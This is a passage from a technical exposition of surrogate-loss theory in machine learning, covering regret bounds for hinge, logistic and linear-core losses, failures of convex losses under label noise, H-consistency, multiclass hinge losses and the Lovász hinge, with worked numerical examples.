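ψ(target regret) ≤ surrogate regret.

For the hinge loss, φ(0) = 1 and H(η) = 2 min(η, 1 − η) = 1 − θ. So ψ(θ) = 1 − (1 − θ) = θ, and the target regret is at most the surrogate regret. The derivation holds even if the bound is twice the target at every input.

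For the base-2 logistic loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − h((1 + θ)/2), where h(p) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Since ψ(θ) is at least θ²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72θ², the target regret is at most about 1.18 times the square root of the surrogate regret. With natural logarithms, the bound is √(2t) for a surrogate regret of t.

The table adds two losses from Bartlett and colleagues. The last column gives the surrogate regret a learner must reach to guarantee a target regret of at most one percentage point.

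| Loss | Best score at η = 0.8 | Lowest expected loss there | ψ(θ) | ψ(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.40 | θ | 0.01 |
| Truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − m)² | 0.6 | 0.64 | θ² | 0.0001 |
| Base-2 logistic | 1.39 | 0.72 | 1 − h((1 + θ)/2) | 0.00007 |
| Exponential, e^(−m) | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.00005 |

These conversions are the best possible without assumptions about the data. For every θ, Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution and a scorer with target regret θ and surrogate regret arbitrarily close to ψ(θ). The bad cases for the logistic loss are inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. With η = 0.505, a score just below zero raises the error one percentage point above its minimum but raises the logistic loss only 0.00007 above its minimum.

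Many real problems have few such inputs, and the square-root bound is then looser than necessary. If no input has a label probability between 0.2 and 0.8, every wrong decision adds at least 0.278 of logistic regret for each 0.6 of target regret. The target regret is therefore at most about 2.2 times the surrogate regret, which is a linear rate instead of the general square-root rate. Bartlett and colleagues prove intermediate rates for distributions in which near-ties are rare but do occur.

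### Straight and curved losses

The difference between θ and θ² matters because it affects how fast the guarantee for the target improves with more training data. Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, compare two typical situations. With a smooth surrogate, the surrogate regret often shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, but a square-root conversion turns this into a guarantee of only 1/√n for the target. With a convex surrogate made of straight pieces, the surrogate regret probably shrinks like 1/√n, and a linear conversion preserves that rate, so the two surrogates end up with the same guaranteed rate for the target.

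They prove two theorems about this for any target with finitely many possible predictions. Every consistent surrogate that is convex and piecewise linear has a linear conversion. If a surrogate instead has a gradient that changes gradually and curves upwards around every point at least as much as some parabola, its conversion can't be better than a square root. They conclude that piecewise-linear surrogates are optimal in many cases. But the two kinds of loss do equally well on the rates above, so their conclusion is a weak reason to abandon a smooth loss that is easier to minimise.

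*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* sharpened the result for binary classification. If φ is convex and twice continuously differentiable, with a negative slope and positive curvature at zero, the tightest bound on excess classification error is, up to constants, the square root of the excess surrogate loss. The paper proves the same rate for the main families of smooth multiclass losses, including the cross-entropy loss that most neural classifiers use.

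A second-order approximation shows where the square root comes from. Near s = 0, at an input where the positive label is slightly more likely, the expected loss is roughly

φ(0) + θ·φ′(0)·s + ½·φ″(0)·s².

As the score increases from zero, the linear term lowers the expected loss at a rate proportional to θ. The quadratic term limits this decrease and puts the minimum at a distance from zero that is also proportional to θ. The reduction in expected loss is proportional to the product of the two, and therefore to θ². It equals θ²·φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)), which for the base-2 logistic loss is the 0.72θ² above. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so its expected value falls in a straight line until s = 1, however small θ is, and the reduction is θ.

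So curvature at zero causes the slow rate, and a loss could be smooth everywhere and still avoid it by being straight around zero.

### Linear-core surrogates

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, build losses of this kind. One version with an exponential tail is

φ(m) = 2 − m for m ≤ 1, and e^(1 − m) for m > 1.

The two pieces meet at m = 1 with the same slope, −1, so the loss is convex and has no kink. (The paper also has a version that curves for margins below −1.) At a score of 1 in the direction of the likelier label, the expected loss is 2 − θ. Hence H is at most 2 − θ, and ψ(θ) = 2 − H is at least θ, which proves the linear rate.

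At η = 0.8, the best score is about 2.39 and the lowest expected loss is about 1.08. The slack is 0.88, compared with 0.52 for the logistic loss and 0.2 for the hinge loss. Although this bound is the loosest of the three, its conversion is as good as the hinge loss's and better than the logistic loss's.

This does not conflict with the 2024 theorem, which requires positive curvature at zero. If the straight segment runs from −τ to τ, the target regret is at most the surrogate regret divided by τ, so the guarantee weakens as the segment shrinks.

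Mohri and Zhong describe their losses as the first explicit smooth, convex losses with linear guarantees. That seems too strong for two labels, because Bartlett and colleagues had already listed a differentiable convex loss with a linear conversion, taken from Marron and Todd's 2002 method, distance-weighted discrimination. With its parameter set to 1, that loss is 2 − m for m ≤ 1 and 1/m for m > 1, which makes it a linear-core loss with a different tail.

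The newer results extend to many labels and to structured outputs such as sequences of tags. In 2025, *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* proved that every target with finitely many predictions and labels has a convex, smooth surrogate with a linear conversion. That construction needs a special rule for turning scores into predictions, and Mohri and Zhong point out that with more than two labels each gradient step requires solving a separate optimisation problem. Their losses have explicit formulas and keep the usual rule of predicting the label with the highest score.

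Their experiments cover several different things:

- **Regret conversion.** For a single input with label probability ½ + δ, and δ from 0.0001 to 0.1, they calculated both regrets exactly. On logarithmic axes the slope was about 1 for the linear-core loss and 0.5 for the logistic loss. With a segment as narrow as τ = 0.00001, the linear-core curve coincided with the logistic one.
- **Noisy labels.** They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after corrupting labels mostly on ambiguous images. With 20% of labels corrupted, test accuracy was 83.2% for cross-entropy and 84.2% for the linear-core loss. At 40% it was 72.9% and 75.5%, and at 60% it was 37.5% and 39.9%.
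- **Speed.** On a word-tagging task with the number of tags inflated to 4,000, a linear-core model reached 83% accuracy in 4.5 seconds. A conditional random field, the standard probabilistic model for such sequences, took 78.4 seconds with the same underlying network.

Only the calculation with a single input directly concerns the conversion rate, and it confirms a theorem rather than testing training. Mohri and Zhong attribute the gain on noisy labels to the constant slope, which stops the learner from fine-tuning its boundary to mislabelled images. They attribute the speed to sampling a few competing outputs instead of processing all of them.

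It's also unclear how much the linear rate reduces the amount of data needed. Smoothness lets gradient descent approach the minimum at a rate of 1/T after T steps, compared with 1/√T for losses with kinks, but that reduces computation, not data. The fast statistical rates that Bartlett and colleagues prove rely on strict convexity, which a loss with a straight segment lacks.

### The freedom to choose any function

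These calculations treat one input at a time. They extend to the whole distribution only if the learner can set the score at each input independently. Bartlett and colleagues therefore let the learner choose any measurable function, which in practice means any function, and Frongillo and Waggoner do the same. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* defends this assumption for very large networks because they can fit almost anything.

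Mohri and Zhong's condition, like the 2024 paper's, is formally weaker. Their model class must be *complete*, meaning that for any input and any score, some scorer in the class gives that input that score. Linear spam filters with an unrestricted bias term satisfy this because the bias can move any one message's score anywhere, though it moves every other message's score by the same amount. For such a class, the guarantees still include the minimisability gaps, which don't shrink as the surrogate regret goes to zero. Zhong even says that consistency over all functions is not relevant to a learner with a restricted class.

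## Linear classifiers: a loose bound with the wrong minimiser

A linear scorer can't set each input's score separately, because every weight affects many scores. The simplest case has one weight w and no bias term, so h(x) = wx. Suppose 90% of cases lie at x = 1 with label +1, and the other 10% lie at x = 20 with label −1. Any positive w misclassifies only the second group, for an error rate of 10%, while any negative w misclassifies only the first, for an error rate of 90%.

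The margin is w for the first group and −20w for the second, so the expected hinge loss is

S(w) = 0.9·max(0, 1 − w) + 0.1·max(0, 1 + 20w).

- For w below −0.05, the second term is zero and S(w) = 0.9(1 − w), which falls as w increases.
- For w between −0.05 and 1, both terms count and S(w) = 1 + 1.1w, which rises.
- For w above 1, the first term is zero and S(w) = 0.1 + 2w, which also rises.

The minimum is therefore at w = −0.05, where the hinge loss is 0.945 and the error rate is 90%. Every positive w has a hinge loss above 1.

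| Weight w | Error rate | Hinge loss | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| −0.05 | 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.011 | 0.911 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The bound is very loose at every optimal scorer, where the slack is 0.9 + 1.1w and approaches 0.9 as w shrinks towards zero. It is almost tight at the trained scorer, where the slack is 0.045. By the slack inequality, the target regret can therefore be at most 0.9 − 0.045 = 0.855, and the actual regret of 0.8 is within this limit.

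The bound is loose because of the distant group. At w = 1, each case at x = 20 has a margin of −20 and a hinge loss of 21 but counts as only one error. These cases contribute 2.1 to the average loss and 0.1 to the error rate. Shrinking w towards zero reduces their loss, but the cases at x = 1 then have scores near zero and a loss of almost 1 each. Setting w = −0.05 eliminates the loss at x = 20 and raises the loss at x = 1 to only 1.05 per case, so training removes a few large losses by adding many small ones.

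No other calibrated convex loss would do better. For a loss φ, the slope of the expected loss at w = 0 is (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20)·φ′(0) = −1.1·φ′(0). A calibrated convex loss has φ′(0) < 0, so this slope is positive. Because the expected loss is convex in w, it is higher at every positive w than at w = 0, and lower at some negative w. Minimising the logistic or exponential loss therefore also gives a negative weight.

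### The best guarantee for a convex loss

A bias term would solve this problem, since wx + b can separate the two groups perfectly, but adding one doesn't always help. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives a one-dimensional distribution on which linear scorers with a bias still fail. In one instance, 49% of cases lie at 0.01 with label +1 and 49% at −0.01 with label −1. The remaining 2% are outliers, half at −1 with label +1 and half at 1 with label −1. Predicting +1 above zero and −1 below it gives an error rate of 2%, but the hinge minimiser has its sign reversed and an error rate of 98%. Using fewer outliers and moving the two main groups closer together can bring the minimiser's error rate arbitrarily close to 100% for any convex loss.

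A low error rate for the best linear classifier therefore does not guarantee a low error rate for the hinge minimiser. Ben-David and colleagues add a margin condition. They scale the inputs to lie within distance 1 of the origin, and assume that some linear scorer with a weight vector no longer than B has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of the cases. The cases that meet this margin lie on the correct side of the boundary, at least 1/B from it. The error rate of the hinge minimiser is then at most (B + 1)ν.

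If the good scorer's scores stay between −B and B, its hinge loss is zero on the cases with a margin of at least 1 and at most B + 1 on the others, so its average hinge loss is at most (B + 1)ν. The minimiser's average hinge loss can't be higher than that, and its error rate can't exceed that average. Unlike the calibration results, this proof relies on the hinge loss being an upper bound.

In the example with one weight, dividing x by 20 puts the inputs at 0.05 and 1. A margin of 1 at 0.05 then requires a weight of 20, so B = 20. With a 0.1 share of outliers, the guarantee is 21 × 0.1 = 2.1, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The guarantee falls below 1 only when the share of outliers is under 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the hinge minimiser in that example becomes positive below the same threshold.

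Ben-David and colleagues also prove that for any convex loss, the minimiser's worst-case error is at least the smaller of (B + 1)ν/2 and 1/2. No convex loss can therefore improve on the hinge loss's guarantee by more than a factor of two, and some are much worse. With B = 10 and ν = 0.1%, minimising the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 1.1%, while the exponential loss has a worst case of at least 12.5%. For large B, the worst case grows with B² for the squared hinge loss and with e^B for the exponential loss. The logistic loss behaves like the hinge loss for large B, because both penalise a distant error roughly in proportion to its distance.

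### Random label noise

The failures so far depend on outliers that no good linear classifier gets right. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, show that randomly flipped labels are enough to cause failure. Boosting builds a weighted vote over simple base classifiers, so its scorer is linear in their outputs. Long and Servedio's theorem covers every convex, non-increasing loss that has a continuous derivative, has a negative slope at zero and approaches zero as the margin grows. As *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) points out, this includes the losses behind AdaBoost, MadaBoost and LogitBoost. The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, because its kink makes the derivative discontinuous.

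For every such loss and every noise rate η between 0 and ½, Long and Servedio construct four examples that some linear scorer classifies perfectly. But when each label flips with probability η, the linear scorer that minimises the expected loss misclassifies two of the four, measured against the clean labels.

All four examples have the label +1. One, which Long and Servedio call the large-margin example, lies at (1, 0). Two "penalisers" lie at (γ, −γ), and a "puller" lies at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the noise rate η. For the logistic loss with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the table compares the best scorer that uses only the first coordinate with the overall minimiser, whose weights are about 2.45 and 9.27.

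| Example | Input | Score, first coordinate only | Score, minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | (1, 0) | 2.49 | 2.45 |
| Penaliser (two copies) | (0.02, −0.02) | 0.05 | −0.14 |
| Puller | (0.02, 0.10) | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Average base-2 logistic loss | | 0.847 | 0.810 |

With 10% of labels flipped, the ideal score for each input is ln 9, about 2.2. Raising the first weight enough to give the three small examples that score would greatly increase the loss on the flipped copies of the large-margin example. The first weight therefore stays near 2.5, and the small examples get scores of only 0.05. Increasing the second weight can still reduce the loss, because each unit adds 0.10 to the puller's score and subtracts only 0.02 from each penaliser's. At the minimiser, the second weight is large enough that both penalisers are misclassified.

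On the noisy labels, the best linear classifier has an error rate of 10%, while the minimiser has an error rate of 50%. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) describes the same pattern in a larger version of the problem, with 21 coordinates, where a majority vote is the best rule but has a very large average loss. Two standard forms of regularisation don't help. Stopping after any fixed number of boosting rounds can leave the error at 50%, and limiting the total size of the weights can leave it arbitrarily close to 50%.

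This is consistent with the consistency theorems for boosting, which, according to Long and Servedio, typically require that a linear scorer can reach a surrogate loss as low as any function can. A learner free to choose any function could give all four examples a score of 2.2, so that every flipped label would incur the same loss. A linear scorer has to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses.

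These data sets depend on the loss through γ. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) gives a less contrived example, in which a single noise pattern raises the error for every convex loss. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the noise flips the labels of points far from the origin. If the best linear classifier through the origin has error rate opt, minimising any convex loss gives an error of at least a constant times opt·√log(1/opt). The increase in error is much smaller than in the other examples, since the extra factor grows very slowly as opt shrinks. It is larger for distributions with heavier tails, which have more distant points.

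### The minimisability gap and H-consistency bounds

Calibration theory compares a scorer with the best of all functions. An *H-consistency bound* instead compares it with the best scorer in the model class, which the literature calls H. In the notation used here, the form that Mohri and Zhong use is

T(h) − inf T + M_T ≤ Γ(S(h) − inf S + M_S)

for every scorer h in H and every distribution, where both infima are over H. The function Γ is increasing and concave, with Γ(0) = 0.

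Γ converts surrogate regret, S(h) − inf S, into target regret, T(h) − inf T. For the hinge loss, Γ(t) = t if the scorers can take any value at each input.

M_T and M_S are the minimisability gaps of the target and the surrogate. Each gap is the infimum of the expected loss over H minus the average of the lowest expected losses that H can achieve at each input separately. It measures how much the expected loss increases because the learner must use one scorer for all inputs. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* shows that the gap is zero when H contains all functions, and that it never exceeds the approximation error, which is the difference in expected loss between the best scorer in H and the best function of any kind.

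In the example with one weight, w = 1 has no loss at x = 1 and w = −0.05 has no loss at x = 20, for both the error rate and the hinge loss. The averages are therefore zero, and the gaps are M_T = 0.1 and M_S = 0.945. At the trained scorer the surrogate regret is zero, and the bound becomes

0.8 + 0.1 ≤ 0 + 0.945.

So the bound limits the target regret to 0.845, and the actual regret is 0.8. Perfect training reduces the surrogate regret on the right-hand side to zero but leaves M_S. On this data the bound reduces to T(h) ≤ S(h), the inequality we started with. The term "H-consistency" is a little misleading here, because a linear class can have such a bound and still contain a hinge minimiser with nearly the worst possible error.

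A positive gap doesn't prove failure, though. If only 1% of the cases lie at x = 20, the hinge minimiser is w = 1, which has the lowest possible error rate, 1%. Its hinge loss is 0.21, so M_S = 0.21 and M_T = 0.01, and the bound still allows a regret of 0.20. Zhong describes the gap as a property of the model class and the distribution that a learner cannot hope to estimate or minimise, which limits the bound's usefulness for a real data set.

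### Other metrics

*Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) applies these bounds to metrics that are more suitable than the error rate when one class is rare or some errors matter more than others. One is the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that the classifier flags. Such metrics are ratios of two averages, so they aren't an average loss over cases.

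Written as a loss, the metric is A(h)/B(h), where B(h) is positive. Let λ* be the lowest ratio that any scorer in H achieves. A scorer minimises the ratio exactly when it minimises A(h) − λ*·B(h), whose minimum is zero. This difference is an average over cases, with a separate cost for each combination of prediction and label. Mao and colleagues replace it with a surrogate that weights a margin loss by these costs, and prove that an H-consistency bound for the unweighted margin loss carries over to the weighted one. The bound stays linear for the hinge loss.

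The learner doesn't know λ*, but a binary search can find it, because the minimum of A(h) − λ·B(h) is positive when λ is below λ* and negative when λ is above it. In practice, the paper suggests tuning λ on held-out data, partly because nobody can calculate the minimisability gap accurately when the classes overlap.

An older method first trains an ordinary classifier and then moves its threshold to suit the metric. In a two-dimensional simulation, Mao and colleagues show that the best linear boundary for one version of the F-measure isn't parallel to the boundary that a support vector machine finds, so no change of threshold could produce it. Their method comes close to the best boundary. This is good evidence against the older method for restricted classes, but the final guarantee still includes the surrogate's minimisability gap. The error rate is one of the metrics the new method covers,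 and on the data with 10% of cases at x = 20, the method would still give a negative w when used with scorers wx and a calibrated convex loss.

### Bounded losses

The most direct fix is the ramp loss, which caps the hinge loss at 1 so that a distant error adds no more to the loss than a near one. In the example with one weight, the expected ramp loss at w = 1 is 0.1, which equals the error rate. The slack at an optimal scorer is now zero, so minimising the ramp loss must minimise the error rate.

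Finding that minimum is harder. Huang, Shi and Suykens (2014), in *Ramp Loss Linear Programming Support Vector Machine*, report that a local minimum of the ramp loss is easy to find because the loss consists of straight pieces. But that minimum need not be the global one. In the example, the expected ramp loss is 0.9 for every w up to −0.05, rises to 1 at w = 0, and then falls to 0.1 at w = 1. A program that starts from the hinge solution, w = −0.05, is already at a local minimum and stays there.

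*Computational Complexity of Linear Large Margin Classification With Ramp Loss* (2015) proves that minimising the ramp loss is NP-hard for linear scorers in general, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance unless P = NP. Minimising the error rate directly is also NP-hard. The ramp loss therefore removes the harmful slack but brings back the computational difficulty that led people to use surrogates.

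In *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties*, Choi, Cepeda and colleagues (2025) tried to minimise a regularised error count exactly by giving each data point a yes-or-no variable that records whether the point may violate its margin. Within ten minutes, a commercial solver could not solve several of the problems with 100 points, or any with 200. Allowing the variables to take fractional values gives essentially the usual hinge-loss problem. They also develop tighter convex approximations that handle thousands of points in seconds, provided each point has only a few features.

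The hardness results concern worst-case data, and assumptions about the inputs can make a bounded loss practical. Diakonikolas and colleagues replace the jump in the zero-one loss with a smooth S-shaped curve and minimise it by stochastic gradient descent. For normally distributed inputs and many heavier-tailed distributions, they prove that the resulting error is at most a constant times opt, plus a small tolerance. No convex loss can achieve this guarantee for all such data. A curve that is too narrow can fail because it puts most of the weight on points near the current boundary, which may all have wrong labels.

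### Richer model classes

Another remedy is to keep the convex loss and enlarge the model class. Adding a bias term allows the scorer −(2/19)x + 21/19, which equals 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 20, so both the hinge loss and the error rate are zero.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, do the same for Long and Servedio's data. They design a boosting algorithm that can build several kinds of model with the same losses. It can fail as badly as Long and Servedio's theorem predicts when it builds linear separators, but it learns the best possible predictor at any noise level below one half when it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers. A tree can put the three distinct inputs in separate leaves and give each its own score, so calibration at each input is enough.

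In their abstract, Mansour and colleagues identify the linear model class as the real cause of the failure, but in their introduction they warn against blaming the model alone. The warning seems right, since switching to the ramp loss can also fix the failure while keeping the class linear. The failure requires both a loss that penalises distant errors heavily and a class that can't adjust scores independently.

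Richer classes also have drawbacks. Ben-David and colleagues concentrate on linear scorers because, with a convex loss, they are essentially the only ones that make training a convex problem. These scorers can be linear in features fixed in advance, but training a neural network that learns its features is not a convex problem, even with the hinge loss. A flexible model can also fit the flipped labels in a finite sample. Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data cover every possible input, so their analysis doesn't address this problem.

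## Classification with many labels: hinge bounds when no label has a majority

With two labels, a learner that can choose any function gets the right decision at every input by minimising the hinge loss. With three or more labels, that is no longer true of the most direct extension of the hinge loss. A program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories has a score s_j for each category j and predicts the category with the highest score. Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, generalised the margin to this setting and trained on all the labels at once, whereas most earlier methods split the task into several two-label problems. When the correct label is y, their loss is

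max(0, 1 − s_y + max_{j≠y} s_j).

The loss is zero when the correct label's score, s_y, is at least 1 higher than every other score. If the program predicts a wrong label, some other score is at least s_y, and the loss is at least 1, so it is an upper bound on the zero-one loss. With two labels, it is the ordinary hinge loss, where f(x) is the difference between the two scores.

The same idea works for structured outputs, such as a grammatical tag for every word in a sentence or a foreground/background label for every pixel in an image. Let Δ(y, z) be the task loss for predicting z when the correct output is y, for example the number of wrong tags. The *structured hinge loss* is

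max_z [Δ(y, z) + s(z)] − s(y),

where z ranges over all possible outputs. The predicted output ẑ has the highest score, so s(ẑ) ≥ s(y). Since ẑ is one of the candidates in the maximum, the loss is at least Δ(y, ẑ) + s(ẑ) − s(y), which is at least Δ(y, ẑ). Suppose the correct tagging scores 5 and a tagging with three errors scores 4. The second tagging alone makes the structured hinge loss at least 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, even if the program predicts the correct one. When Δ is the zero-one loss, the structured hinge loss is the Crammer–Singer loss.

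### Three labels without a majority

Suppose that at some input the three possible labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The best prediction is label 1, with an error rate of 0.6.

| Scores | Prediction | Error rate | Expected Crammer–Singer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | depends on the tie-break | 0.6 or 0.7 | 1 |
| (0, 0.01, 0) | label 2 | 0.7 | 1.004 |
| (0.1, 0, 0) | label 1 | 0.6 | 1.02 |
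| (1, 0, 0) | label 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

No scores do better than a three-way tie. Let the top-scoring label have probability p and lead the next one by a ≥ 0. Its own loss is at least 1 − a, and the loss for every other label is at least 1 + a. The expected loss is therefore at least

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 + a) = 1 + a(1 − 2p).

A lead reduces the loss when the leading label is correct and increases it by the same amount when it isn't, so a lead lowers the expected loss only if the leading label has a probability above one half. Here p is at most 0.4, so the best lead is a = 0. Lowering any remaining score then only adds to the expected loss, so all three scores must be equal at the minimum.

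The learner in this example knows the exact probabilities and can choose any scores, so neither more data nor a richer model class would help. Scorers that predict label 1 have slack above 0.4, but it can be arbitrarily close to 0.4. At a tie that the program resolves in favour of label 2, the slack is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The slack inequality therefore limits the regret to 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which equals the actual regret.

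The possible loss of accuracy grows with the number of labels. If one of 1,000 labels has probability 0.49 and the other 999 share the rest equally, the minimiser still gives every label the same score. The error rate is 51% when predicting the most likely label, but about 99.9% after an unlucky tie-break.

If a label has probability p above one half, the minimiser gives it a lead of 1, and the expected loss is 2(1 − p). Otherwise all scores are equal and the expected loss is 1. These are twice the lowest expected losses in a problem where abstaining has a loss of ½ and an error has a loss of 1. So a program can use the scores to decide when to abstain, but if it has to answer despite a tie, they don't show which label to choose.

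Cross-entropy, another convex loss, avoids the problem with the same number of scores. In base 2, it is log₂(1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^(s_j − s_y)). The scores that minimise its expected value are the natural logarithms of the label probabilities, up to a common constant, so label 1's score exceeds the other two by ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

### When a perfect scorer exists

The Crammer–Singer loss does much better when some scorer in the model class makes no errors. Suppose such a scorer puts the correct label ahead by 2 on 70% of inputs, by 0.5 on 20% and by 0.1 on 10%. Its average loss is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. Without changing any prediction, doubling all the scores reduces the loss to 0.08, and multiplying the original scores by 10 reduces it to zero.

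If some inputs have leads arbitrarily close to zero, the average loss approaches zero as the scale grows but never reaches it, as with the ramp loss. In both cases, the bound is tight at the optimum, so minimising it also minimises the error rate.

Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, prove this for every model class that allows rescaling, including linear scorers and deep networks without a squashing function at the output. They call the property *realisable H-consistency*, which means that on any problem that some scorer in the class H solves perfectly, driving the surrogate regret within H to zero also drives the error rate to zero.

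### An inconsistent loss that beats a consistent one

Long and Servedio compared the Crammer–Singer loss with a consistent loss that treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question:

−s_y + Σ_z ln(1 + e^(s_z)).

They generated inputs with 100 coordinates and used a linear scorer to assign each one to one of ten classes, so a perfect linear scorer existed. The scorer's ten weight vectors lay in a random two-dimensional plane, which made some classes similar to each other. For each loss, they trained a linear scorer on 10,000 examples, with 100 passes over the data and very light regularisation, and tested it on another 10,000. They repeated this with five different labelling scorers.

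The inconsistent Crammer–Singer loss gave an average test accuracy of 94.4%, and the consistent loss gave 87.5%. In one of the five repetitions, the accuracies were 94.2% and 82.6%, respectively.

A smaller example in the same paper shows the cause without any sampling or optimisation error. Eight inputs lie at equal distances around a circle, each with its own label. Four have probability 0.2 each, and the four between them have 0.05 each. Using each input's own coordinates as the weights for its label classifies everything correctly. Multiplying these weights by 3.42 makes every correct label's score lead the others by at least 1, which brings the Crammer–Singer loss to zero.

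The linear minimiser of the consistent loss misclassifies all four rare inputs, an error rate of 20%. At a rare input, the correct label scores about 0.40 and each neighbouring label about 1.47. Raising the rare label's score there would also raise it at the two neighbouring inputs, which are four times as common. The consistent loss penalises that increase even when the correct label still has the highest score at those neighbours. The Crammer–Singer loss depends only on the correct label's lead, so it does not penalise the increase once the lead reaches 1.

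Long and Servedio attribute the success of the Crammer–Singer loss to this competition between scores rather than to its hinge shape. Their proof also works for smooth functions of the lead. They suggest that realisable H-consistency may sometimes be a better guide to accuracy than consistency. This is reasonable for clean data and a restricted class, but they used only synthetic data without label noise. The three-label example shows how the loss can fail when labels are noisy.

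A single loss can have both properties. Cross-entropy is consistent, and it is also realisable H-consistent for classes that allow rescaling. The second property holds because scaling up a perfect scorer drives the loss to zero, while any wrong prediction keeps it at 1 or more in base 2. This lower bound holds because a wrong prediction makes at least one term in the sum at least 1. So the experiment is evidence against scoring each label separately with a linear model, rather than against consistent losses in general.

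Changing the model class can also make the separate yes-or-no losses work. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* derives a class of scoring functions over which minimising these losses recovers the best linear model. Zhong describes the functions as piecewise linear and the class as larger than the original linear one.

### The Lovász hinge

In image segmentation, a program labels each of k pixels as foreground (+1) or background (−1). If the task loss is the number of wrong pixels, the sum of the k hinge losses is a consistent surrogate. But many people judge a segmentation by its *Jaccard loss*, the number of wrong pixels divided by the number of pixels that are wrong or belong to the true foreground. If an object covers four pixels, and the prediction misses one of them and labels one background pixel as foreground, the Jaccard loss is 2/5.

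Such a loss is a function F of the set of wrong pixels. It is *submodular* if an extra error never increases F by more when there are already more errors, and *modular* if the increase from each error doesn't depend on the others. The Lovász extension turns a submodular F into a convex function of k non-negative numbers, one for each pixel. It sorts the numbers from largest to smallest, multiplies each by the increase in F when its pixel is added to the pixels before it, and sums the results. The *Lovász hinge* applies this procedure to the k hinge losses.

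If F = 1 for one error and F = 1.5 for two, then two pixels with hinge losses of 2 and 0.5 have a Lovász hinge of 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25. Every wrong pixel has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the Lovász hinge is an upper bound on F as long as extra errors never reduce F.

Despite its wide use in segmentation, nobody had settled whether this surrogate was consistent until Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve (2022), in *The Structured Abstain Problem and the Lovász Hinge*, proved that it is consistent only when F is modular. The two-pixel example illustrates their argument:

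1. Suppose all four labellings are equally likely. Setting both scores to 0 gives two hinge losses of 1 and a Lovász hinge of 1.5, whatever the true labels are. Setting each score to +1 or −1 gives an average of 1.75.
2. Now raise the probability of (+, +) to 0.325 and lower the other three to 0.225. The best prediction is (+, +), but the scores (1, 1) have an expected Lovász hinge of 1.575, so (0, 0) still wins.
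3. By symmetry, (0, 0) also wins if (−, −) is the labelling with probability 0.325.
4. Any rule for turning scores into labels must give one answer for (0, 0), and that answer is wrong in at least one of these two cases.

For a general submodular F, the costs of a set of errors and of the complementary set add up to at least the cost of getting every pixel wrong. Averaged over all sets, F is therefore at least half that cost, and strictly more unless F is modular. This makes zero scores better than definite ones when all labellings are equally likely, and a small enough change in the probabilities preserves the advantage. (The size of the change printed in the 2022 paper is never below 1, so it can't be a mixing probability, but the later version gives a valid one.)

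The 2022 proof assumes that F is the same for every true labelling, which isn't true of the Jaccard loss. An extended version, *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025), covers the Jaccard loss for three or more pixels when the program uses the sign of each score to predict.

The Lovász hinge is consistent for a different task, in which the program may abstain on any of the pixels. If W is the set of wrong pixels among those it labels and A is the set on which it abstains, the loss is F(W) + F(W ∪ A). The loss is 2F(W) when the program labels every pixel. In the two-pixel example, abstaining on both gives a loss of 1.5, while labelling both gives a loss of 0, 2 or 3. Abstaining wherever a score is close to zero isn't consistent in general, so Finocchiaro and colleagues derive a rule based on gaps in the sorted sizes of the scores.

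They tested a family of these rules on photographs from the Pascal VOC 2012 dataset, after training a segmentation network with the Lovász hinge for the Jaccard loss. The rule that abstained least labelled nearly every pixel, with 87.9% accuracy. The one that abstained most skipped 5.6% of pixels and got 89.9% of the rest right, which implies that the network's labels were right on only about 55% of the skipped pixels. This is good evidence that scores near zero mark real uncertainty. But the experiment doesn't show how much the inconsistency reduces accuracy, because it has no comparison with a consistent surrogate.

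### What an inconsistent surrogate guarantees

A proof that a surrogate is inconsistent does not show how much target regret can remain. Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, measure this with a *calibration function* H(ε), the smallest surrogate regret at a single input over all scores and label probabilities for which the target regret is at least ε. A surrogate is *consistent up to level η* if H(ε) is positive for every ε above η. Ordinary consistency is the case η = 0.

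For the Crammer–Singer loss and the zero-one loss, η is ½. If the likeliest label has probability p above one half, predicting another label costs at least 1 in expected surrogate loss, against a minimum of 2(1 − p). The surrogate regret is therefore at least 2p − 1. The target regret is at most p, so after averaging over all inputs,

target regret ≤ ½ + ½ × surrogate regret.

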